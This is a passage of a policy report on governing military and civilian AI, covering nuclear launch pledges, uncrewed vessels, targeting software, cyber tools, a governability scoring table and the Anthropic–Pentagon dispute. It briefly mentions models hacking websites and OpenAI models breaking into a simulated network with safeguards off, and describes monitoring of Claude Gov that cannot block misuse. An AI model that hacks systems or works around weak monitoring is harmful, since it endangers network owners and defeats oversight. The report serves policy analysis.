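American policy has changed since Lima. A national security memorandum that Biden issued in October 2024 had prohibited using AI to get around launch procedures. Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026. The White House's summary of the new one, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises clear accountability through the chain of command but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Separately, a defence law that Congress passed in December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action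 in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In November 2026, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concluded that governments had found AI launch decisions relatively easy to disavow but had not formally committed to renouncing them.

No rival could check such a commitment, because the relevant computers sit in bunkers and secure headquarters. AI can also influence a launch decision without making it. The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to how the command interprets large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball. If a president with only minutes to act ordered a launch because of a mistaken AI assessment, the launch would still comply with the Lima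 statement, because the president made the decision.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore argues that states need to turn the principle into "operational safeguards". For example, a state might forbid officers to treat an AI system's warning as real until a different kind of sensor confirms it. The state could explain the rule to its rivals without showing them any code, though they would still have to take its word that officers followed it.

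### Ships and aircraft that meet in peacetime

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed weapons at each other and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea that required their ships to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and stop simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review incidents. The agreement needed no inspectors because each crew could watch the other. It did not prevent every deliberate confrontation. In 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to push them out of waters the Soviet Union claimed.

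Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model, with rules for how uncrewed vessels behave near other ships and perhaps for how an armed one signals that it may use force. A rule might, for example, require an autonomous vessel to stay at least 500 metres from a foreign warship. A radar recording could prove a violation whether software or a distant operator had steered the vessel. The proposal applies Vaynman and Volpe's advice to manage behaviour when capabilities are too hard to limit.

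States could also update existing rules, such as the international collision regulations and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies including those of China and the United States adopted in 2014. The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing". A vessel without a crew can do this only with cameras and microphones, and governments could decide whether that meets the requirement before an accident forces them to.

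Navies would lose little under such rules, because they could keep all their vessels and weapons. Two countries could also adopt them without waiting for others. But the rules would achieve little in a war, when navies are trying to sink each other's ships.

Two earlier incidents suggest how a dispute over an uncrewed craft might go. In March 2023 the United States said a Russian fighter jet had collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea. Russia denied any contact. The Americans published the drone's video, which showed a jet dumping fuel as it approached and a damaged propeller afterwards. Russia did not admit fault, but other governments could judge the evidence. In 2019, after Iran shot down a large American drone, Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

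People were flying both of these drones remotely, but the same considerations apply to autonomous ones. Commanders may take more risks when they send out or confront a craft with nobody aboard, which makes rules more useful but also makes violations more tempting. Lamberth and Scharre add that a software update could quickly change how a vessel behaves, so its years of good conduct would be weaker evidence of its future behavior than a human crew's would be. A violation would still be visible when it happened.

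### Software that recommends targets

Armies have traditionally passed information from a sensor through a chain of people to whoever fires the weapon. A US government commission, quoted in the Arms Control Association's speech, predicted in 2021 that AI would automate some of these steps. Software can combine satellite images, phone records and drone video into a list of suggested targets. A person may approve each target, and an ordinary aircraft or gun may carry out the attack. Such software is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and the definition that experts agreed on in Geneva may not cover it.

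Israel's war in Gaza produced the best-known dispute about these systems. In April 2024, the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

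Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in less than three working days. They would comply with a rule that a person must approve every target, but would have little time to find mistakes. A stricter rule could set a minimum review time or require a second source of evidence, but an outsider would need the headquarters' records to check whether officers followed it.

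The Israeli reply also shows how hard it would be to define targeting software. A program that cross-references phone numbers and addresses does ordinary data analysis, and it becomes targeting software only when someone uses its results to choose whom to attack. The same program might find hostages or plan aid deliveries. Armies would therefore resist a ban on the software much more than a rule about how officers use its results.

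Limiting military AI through its suppliers is more promising, because there are few of them. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. But the American government has tried to prevent suppliers from setting conditions. During contract negotiations in February, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which largely barred it from federal contracts, and that the dispute went to court.

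The memorandum that Trump signed in June directs departments to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system the military depends on. A supplier can still refuse to sell, but a competitor may then take its place. Anthropic's conditions also did not cover software that only recommends targets. Armies' own lawyers and auditors, and legislators with access to secret records, are better placed to check this software than any foreign inspector or supplier.

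### Cyber operations

Finding a flaw in a computer program is the first step both in repairing it and in breaking into the computers that run it. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding such flaws. The company and the Trump administration first tried to restrict access to the model, but Klare reports that experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would soon have them. An executive order in June called for a clearinghouse where government and industry could find and repair flaws together. A ban on AI that finds flaws would also have banned this defensive work.

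Hacking tools are easy to copy and hard to keep secret. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, North Korean hackers had used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Inspectors and spy satellites cannot count such tools, and a government that showed its tools to an inspector would make them useless, because the target could then repair the flaws they exploit.

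Intelligence agencies also have a lot to lose from limits on hacking tools, which, unlike most weapons, are used every day in peacetime. Cyber issues remained unresolved after Trump and Xi met in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Trump's comments afterwards seemed to equate U.S. and Chinese actions in cyberspace.

Rules about what hackers may attack are clearer than rules about their tools. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a voluntary norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. The attack was obvious immediately, but the American and British governments took years to publicly attribute it to Russian military intelligence. Russia was already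 fighting in eastern Ukraine, so it might also have argued that a peacetime rule did not apply.

The most useful narrow limit might be a promise not to hack nuclear command systems, because an intrusion that looked like preparation for an attack would endanger both sides. Even this promise would be hard to keep, because the Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems. The Arms Control Association warns that an attack on the conventional part could then look like an attack on the nuclear part.

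### Is an unverifiable pledge empty?

Critics can point out that a government loses nothing by making a pledge that nobody can check. It can promise what it intended to do anyway, or cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did after joining the biological weapons ban. A pledge might even do harm if it persuaded others to stop preparing for a violation.

The counterargument is that states keep many promises without inspectors because keeping them is in their interest. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an informal arrangement has limited exports of certain missiles. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both showed restraint, without any formal agreement, in deploying neutron bombs. Lamberth and Scharre also write that Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught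 with it.

Reciprocity worked for the bayonet because enemy soldiers could see it. A state can't retaliate against a violation it doesn't know about. Reciprocity could therefore support rules for ships, and to some extent rules about the effects of cyberattacks, but it does little to support a pledge about software inside a nuclear bunker. That pledge depends almost entirely on each government's own fear of a mistaken launch.

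A promise about commercial spying shows how closely compliance can follow a state's interests. In September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies. The security firm FireEye later found far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement may have reinforced a change China was making for other reasons, but it did not last when relations worsened.

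A nuclear pledge has a better chance, because a mistaken launch would be a catastrophe for the country that launched, while stolen trade secrets benefit the thief. Self-interest already gives countries a reason to keep the pledge, but making it can still help. An officer or legislator can cite it when a contractor offers to automate another step, and it may reassure a rival that might otherwise automate its own forces out of fear. But the pledge only reassures rivals who believe it. They would have the least reason to believe a government that expects a surprise attack on its leaders, because that government has the strongest motive to automate.

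This makes the Lima statement useful but weak. It would be more convincing if governments also described their safeguards and discussed false alarms with each other. Chatham House suggests that the United States and China could set up an AI hotline and discuss how to handle AI errors.

### The declaration and the summits

Two sets of nonbinding documents cover military AI more broadly. The United States published its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, on the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. The declaration applies to decision-support software as well as weapons. Its ten measures include testing systems throughout their lives, training the people who use them and being able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

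| Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration (2023) | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| The Hague summit (2023) | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul summit (2024) | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña summit (2026) | 35 | No | No |

The declaration gained endorsements as its text became weaker. The first version included a commitment to human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The American government dropped this commitment from the revised version of November 2023, when dozens of other countries joined. China did not endorse the Seoul summit document of September 2024, which restored it. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted human control only over the decision itself. This sequence is consistent with China being willing to rule out a computerised launch but not to accept limits on the rest of its command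 system, though it may have had other objections to the Seoul text.

It is hard to find a military practice that the declaration changed. The United States based much of it on policies its armed forces already had. The signatories don't have to show what they changed after signing, and they face no inspections or penalties. The clearest result was practical cooperation. At their first full meeting, in March 2024, the signatories planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Such cooperation could help a smaller army that has never written its own testing rules, even if it doesn't restrain a large one.

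By 2026 the American government had largely stopped leading this work. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit in February endorsed the final document, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. Britain and France were among them, so two nuclear powers remain in the process. Delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

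Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which have hosted the summits, to continue without waiting for the United States and China. They suggest the summits could provide some of the training and advice that countries used to receive under the American declaration. This might spread good practice, but it can't produce restraint between the two countries with the most advanced military AI.

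The United States has also retreated at the UN. It voted for a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, arguing that the latter risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The June 2026 memorandum still requires rigorous testing of AI systems across the American national security agencies, much as the declaration does. Commanders have a reason to test software whether or not their government supports the declaration, because they don't want it to fail in combat, but they have no similar reason to give up software that works.

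## How do the targets compare when scored side by side?

The scores below rate each target on the four conditions for governance. They are this report's own judgements based on the evidence, and others could reasonably score the targets differently.

A score depends on the rule as well as the activity, so the table lists one rule for each target. For the number of actors, 2 means about a dozen or fewer, 1 means dozens and 0 means hundreds or more. For the other conditions, 2 means favourable, 1 means mixed and 0 means unfavourable.

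| Target and rule | Few actors | Verifiability | Low stakes | Clear line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs: a limit on size | 2: five leading American developers and a few Chinese ones | 1: large sites are visible, but a secret run inside one is not | 0: developers would lose expected growth, and governments fear falling behind | 1: a FLOP limit is exact but soon out of date |
| Hosted models: safeguards for the public | 2: about a dozen companies run the main chatbots | 2: officials can test the product and demand its logs | 1: the product stays on sale, but some users may leave | 1: a notice that a chatbot is not human is clear, but "safe" is not |
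| Open-weight models: limits on private use | 0: anyone can have a copy | 0: no provider sees how people use it | 1: most users would lose little, but some would lose useful freedom | 1: some uses are plainly criminal, but many are hard to classify |
| Live police facial recognition: limits on scanning crowds | 1: 43 forces in England and Wales (the US, with about 18,000 agencies, would score 0) | 1: cameras are visible, but only an auditor can check watchlists | 1: police would lose some arrests but keep other methods | 1: live and slightly delayed searches overlap |
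| Nudification apps: a ban | 0: many small sites, often abroad | 2: anyone can upload a test picture | 2: established companies lose almost nothing | 2: the app's main function is the banned act |
| Small autonomous weapons: a ban | 0: hundreds of drone makers, plus anyone who can modify a drone | 0: an attack looks the same whether a pilot or software chose the target | 1: the gain over piloted drones is uncertain | 1: experts have agreed on a definition, but not on what human control requires |
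| Nuclear launch decisions: a promise to leave them to people | 2: nine states | 0: the computers sit in bunkers | 2: governments already fear a mistaken launch | 1: AI can influence a decision without making it |

Two rules for the same target can score very differently. A requirement to test open-weight models before release would score better than a limit on private use, because far fewer companies publish powerful models than use them, and releases are public.

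### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

The simplest way to rank the targets is to add their scores. But the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining several measures into one, points out that this lets a high score on one condition make up for a low score on another. Ranking each target by its lowest score prevents this.

Two other methods fall in between. One counts stakes twice, because Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit. The other multiplies the scores, which favours targets with balanced scores. It adds one to each score before multiplying, since a single zero would otherwise make the product zero.

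| Target | Sum (maximum 8) | Stakes counted twice (maximum 10) | Product (maximum 81) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | 6 | 7 | 36 | 1 |
| Nudification apps | 6 | 8 | 27 | 0 |
| Nuclear launch decisions | 5 | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Live police facial recognition | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Frontier training runs | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Open-weight models | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Small autonomous weapons | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

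The first three methods put the same three targets at the top and the same two at the bottom. Ranking by each target's lowest score moves facial recognition up to joint first with hosted models and leaves the other five targets tied at zero. The nuclear promise therefore ties with a ban on autonomous weapons, even though the promise fails one condition and the ban fails two.

Even the starting point of the scale affects the result. If the scores stayed at 0 to 2, multiplying them would also give those five targets zero.

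Lopsided cases cause the same trouble elsewhere. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) applied 13 methods to ten invented countries. Three countries with balanced results never moved more than two places. A rich country with an almost ruined environment ranked first under one method, a statistical technique that the paper warns against. Even without that result, its rank varied from sixth to tenth, and one method excluded it altogether.

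### The same total can need different remedies

Frontier training scores 2, 1, 0, 1 and live facial recognition scores 1, 1, 1, 1, so both total 4. If better inspection raised verifiability from 1 to 2 for each, both totals would rise to 5. This would be real progress for facial recognition, because officers would know that an auditor could find an improper watchlist. But the developers and governments that oppose a limit on training would still have most of their reasons to do so.

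A limit on training therefore needs to be less of a burden on those who comply. For example, it could bind all the main competitors at once, or apply only to training runs larger than any company has yet carried out. The rules on facial recognition need several modest changes, such as access to search logs, a fixed delay after which a search no longer counts as live, and tighter limits on watchlists. Each would help a little even without the others.

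The conditions also affect each other, and no method of combining the scores accounts for this. Scher and Thiergart argue that effective verification could help bring about an agreement. A government that can see its rival complying has less to fear from complying itself, so better inspection might lower the stakes too, though it probably wouldn't reassure investors who had paid for rapid growth.

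### When is one failed condition fatal?

An agreement that fails one condition will fail unless something else makes up for it. The American and Soviet missile treaties could have complicated rules because they had only two parties and applied in peacetime. Rules on how armies use a weapon in war have had neither advantage. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 past attempts at arms control and classify three as regulating use instead of banning a weapon or limiting its numbers. They rate the submarine and landmine rules as failures and the incendiary weapon rules as a mixed success.

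An agreement that is hard to verify can still work if states have little to gain by cheating. The 1971 ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed relies on complaints to the UN Security Council instead of standing inspectors, yet Scharre and Lamberth rate it a success. States had little to gain from putting weapons there. They would also gain little by breaking a promise about nuclear launches, so that promise may work despite its zero for verifiability. A zero is more serious for autonomous weapons, because an army might win battles by cheating.

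Governance fails when there are many actors and any one of them can undo the others' work. One person who removes an open-weight model's safeguards and posts the result can make it available worldwide. But closing one nudification site may spare some victims even if other sites stay open. Similarly, each country that destroys its mines under the landmine treaty makes some places safer, even if other countries keep theirs.

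High stakes do the most damage to rules that need the consent of those they bind. The Treaty of Versailles forced Germany to limit its arms production after the First World War, although Germany had strong reasons to refuse. According to Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix, Allied inspectors could force their way into factories but struggled to tell military from civilian machinery in a country with about 7,000 factories. One firm, Rhein-Metall, built artillery under the guise of railway work. Legislatures can also impose rules without consent on companies, which can lobby and sue but have no veto.

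Within verification, strength in one part can't make up for weakness in another. Baker and colleagues based their split between declared and undeclared work on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem into stopping uncontrolled hardware purchases, finding hardware outside the control system and preventing hardware inside it from escaping. They then look for the part that would fail first, which is the same reasoning as taking the lowest score.

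### Two disputed scores

The score of 2 for the number of frontier developers may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous abilities may come to need less computing power, which would let more actors violate an agreement. A limit meant to keep those abilities out of reach would then have to cover dozens of developers, which would lower the score to 1.

The score of 2 for the stakes of a nudification ban is also open to challenge. Established companies would lose almost nothing, but the owner of a dedicated app would lose the whole business. If only those owners count, the score should be 0. The score of 2 reflects their lack of political influence, which made the ban easier to pass but gives them no reason to obey it.

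With both changes, hosted models stay first with 6 and nuclear launch decisions come second with 5. Nudification apps fall from joint first to joint third with facial recognition, on 4, and frontier training drops to 3. Open-weight models and autonomous weapons remain last, still on 2 each. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore fairly stable, while the order in the middle depends on one or two judgements.

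The conditions have equal weight, but some affect the ranking more than others. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) proposes a statistical measure of how much each variable affects an index, but here the scores are enough to show it. Six of the seven targets score 1 for a clear line, so that condition has little effect on the ranking. Without it, the only change in the order is that nudification apps tie with nuclear launch decisions instead of with hosted models.

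*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries on their preparation for the possibility of sentient AI, cites a warning that an index without robustness tests can be "constructed to tell any story". Its top two and bottom two countries stayed the same under every set of weights it tried, but France rose two places under a scoring method that rewards balance.

### What a single score for AI would hide

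The seven totals average 4.1 out of 8. By condition, the averages are 1.0 for few actors, 0.9 for verifiability, 1.1 for low stakes and 1.1 for a clear line. Only facial recognition scores close to the average on every condition. On few actors, for example, three targets score 0 and three score 2. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that AI is moderately governable in every respect and recommend modest improvements everywhere.

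The average also depends on which targets the table includes. Adding hacking tools and targeting software, with perhaps 2 points each, would lower it to 3.7 without making any existing target harder to govern.

Published scores have the same weakness when they are reported as one average. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on an online forum, scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on how well they cover 29 kinds of risk. The scale ran from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement, and the average was 0.64. After the risks were grouped into eight categories, only 2 percent of the scores were 3.

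That is useful evidence that enforcement is rare. The average is less informative because it counts a company's plan for testing dangerous models as a failure if the plan says nothing about unemployment. The post scores what documents contain, so a detailed voluntary promise can outscore a law. Anthropic's safety policy gets 2.3 for keeping AI under control, while the EU AI Act gets 1.3. The post gives its reasons for each score, which makes these scoring choices easy to challenge.

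*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* assesses nine policy areas separately. It finds strong benefits from international oversight of companies that provide computing power, but lower or mixed benefits for the distribution of chips, although the two areas concern much of the same hardware. The assessment covers whether international rules would be worth having, but countries may still find it impossible to agree on a worthwhile rule.

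### Do the scores match the outcomes?

| Target | Rules by December 2026 | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | Regulators' orders, state laws and settlements | Providers have added some safeguards |
| Nudification apps | An EU ban | Nine of the ten leading sites were still accessible from the EU on the first day |
| Nuclear launch decisions | Political promises | No outsider can check |
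| Live police facial recognition | An EU ban with exceptions, and British court rulings | Use is growing in Britain |
| Frontier training runs | Disclosure laws and a voluntary accord | No limit on size |
| Open-weight models | Duties on some developers before release | Little control after download |
| Small autonomous weapons | A mandate for two more years of work | No specific international limit |

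The totals fit the top and bottom of this table reasonably well. The separate scores for nudification apps also fit their strict ban and weak compliance, because low stakes and a clear line make a ban easier to pass, but having many actors makes it harder to enforce. The total better predicts whether governments adopt a rule, while the lowest score better predicts what will go wrong afterwards.

Facial recognition fits the ranking less well. It fails none of the four conditions, so ranking targets by their lowest score puts it level with hosted models. Yet British police are using it more, and some American governments have dropped or relaxed their bans. The conditions don't account for governments both writing these rules and employing the police.

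Autonomous weapons also fit the scores poorly. They score below frontier training, but diplomats have a mandate to draft an international instrument on them, while no comparable negotiations exist on the size of training runs.

### Why does frontier training have such light rules?

No limit on frontier training exists, though one might seem easier to introduce than a limit on drones because frontier training involves few developers and enormous data centers. There are three plausible explanations for this.

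**High stakes.** Governments have adopted the rules that burden developers least. The EU, California and New York have passed reporting requirements. The White House accord follows the same pattern, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the rule in the first table were a national reporting requirement instead of a limit, the score for low stakes would rise from 0 to 2 and the total from 4 to 6, level with hosted models.

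**Disagreement about the danger.** Scharre and Lamberth note that states did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them. Frontier training has produced no comparable disaster, and people who look at the same models disagree about whether one is likely. The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI, while *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Disclosure rules are a sensible choice for a legislature that doesn't yet know who is right, because they produce information.

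Models large enough to pass the American compute thresholds have existed only since 2025. Arms control has usually taken much longer than that. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, 27 years after the first atomic bombs, and states agreed to destroy their chemical weapons 78 years after the gas attack at Ypres. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, so the current rules may be an early stage.

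Newness is the weakest of the three explanations on its own. Nudification apps are also new, and the EU banned them within a year of the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. Legislators can act quickly when the harm is obvious and few influential companies object.

The other two explanations are harder to separate because both predict rules that require disclosure but set no limit. The evidence is better for high stakes, since the rules closely follow what developers can afford. But disagreement probably makes the stakes matter more. States could ban blinding lasers on limited evidence because they were giving up little, whereas a government would want much stronger evidence before restricting companies worth trillions of dollars.

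A serious accident would help show whether disagreement or the stakes are the main obstacle to a limit on training. If it is disagreement, a limit should become much more likely once the danger is plain. If it is the stakes, governments may demand more tests and audits but still avoid a limit. So far, incidents in which models hacked websites have led to subpoenas and promises of better controls. This fits the second prediction, but the incidents may not have been serious enough to test the first.

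### How far to trust the scores

Seven targets are too few to establish a pattern, and the selection is partly arbitrary. All the scores also came after the outcomes were known, which makes it easy to rate the stakes lower for bans that passed than for bans that didn't. A scorer who had never heard of the EU's ban might have given nudification apps a 1. Vaynman and Volpe tell scorers to check at the end whether different categories would have changed the result. This helps with the choice of rows but can't remove hindsight.

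The table also compares domestic laws with treaties. A single legislature can impose safeguards on hosted models, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons under the existing convention needs every party's consent. A score of 1 for stakes is therefore a much bigger obstacle to the weapons ban. Among the four targets that mainly depend on domestic or EU law, the order of the totals matches the outcomes fairly well. Among the three that depend on agreements between rival states, the order doesn't match the outcomes for frontier training and autonomous weapons.

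Predictions would test the scores more fairly, because nobody can adjust the scores to fit results that don't exist yet. The experts on autonomous weapons report back in 2028. Judging by these scores, they are unlikely to agree on a binding ban that outsiders can verify, and more likely to agree on general wording about human control. If the major military powers accepted inspections of their small drones before they accepted any limit on training runs, the scores for both targets would need rethinking.

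## Do limits on one target hold when models move between them?

In 2026 Anthropic supplied versions of its Claude models to the general public, to approved cybersecurity organisations and to the US armed forces. Separate scores are misleading if people can get around a limit on one use by moving the same model to another use. Whether they can depends mostly on who runs the model and how soon someone else publishes an equally good one.

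### How long until anyone can download it?

A hosted model's safeguards prevent misuse only until an open-weight model with the same abilities comes out. Estimates of how long that takes range from about two to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the scores of leading open-weight models on a general index of abilities with the dates when a publicly available closed model first reached those scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

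However, users needed a closed provider for this level of ability for only 64 days, because Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The other 29 days have passed since then, and the lag will grow by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. A regulator who wants to know how long a provider's safeguards can remain effective should therefore use the lag on the day an open-weight model is released. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

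Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity. In October it put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

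The two estimates differ partly because of timing. Epoch AI counted back from October, but Z.ai had already announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, when Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) appeared. Counting back from August would shorten the gap to four or five months. Epoch AI also published its analysis before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

The gap between open-weight and closed models probably also depends on the subject. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had lagged on its general index by an average of four months since January, which is less than its figure for cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap also varies between kinds of hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed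 models from four months before, but only matched a model from almost seven months before on a long simulated attack against a company network.

Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that used 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. A published claim based on standard coding tests placed the model above Claude Opus 4.7, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a test CAISI wrote itself.

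### What does the delay buy?

Even a gap of a few months can be useful. AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare, because those with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. But the gap is getting shorter than the six to ten months the institute measured in 2025.

Repairs can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

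AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one that can match GPT-6 Astra should appear around spring 2027. This projection is rough, and AISI cautioned in its earlier study that past gaps don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump closed models made in April.

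A limit on training would work differently from a limit on access. If it bound only American developers, Chinese developers would probably catch up within months and could then publish stronger models than American developers could legally train. Catching up might take longer if they now rely on the outputs of American models to train their own.

A compute limit that bound every developer would block a given set of abilities only until better methods made them achievable with the permitted compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach the same performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted compute today would fit under the limit after about 27 months. The number of developers who comply therefore matters more than the exact size of the lag.

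### From a public product to a military network

A military that buys a commercial model may not get the safeguards the public gets. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how little control a supplier may have after the sale.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out undisputed facts about two versions of Claude. The public version has three protections: training that steers it away from harmful behaviour, software that detects and sometimes blocks misuse, and a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a separate version, Claude Gov. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything.

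The military usage policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company added that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

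On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

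Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon had already announced a deal with OpenAI.

Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed. On August 27 the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a chance to respond first. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different procurement law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

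The case was still open in November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on October 13, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. But even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the two restrictions, because the California court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

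The Pentagon's best argument is the one Hegseth made to Anthropic, that no supplier would have a veto over the military. It is strange for an unelected company to set limits on a country's armed forces. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the military, but maintained that the restrictions concerned broad kinds of use and did not interfere in particular operations. Both positions leave a gap where the law is missing or out of date. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "all lawful uses" could permit a great deal. Congress could close this gap for every supplier at once.

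Without such a law, a supplier's conditions are weak because it can't check whether the customer keeps them, and the customer can buy from a competitor that has none. Hegseth pointed out at the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Insisting on conditions can also be expensive. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts.

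### Models that stay inside the company

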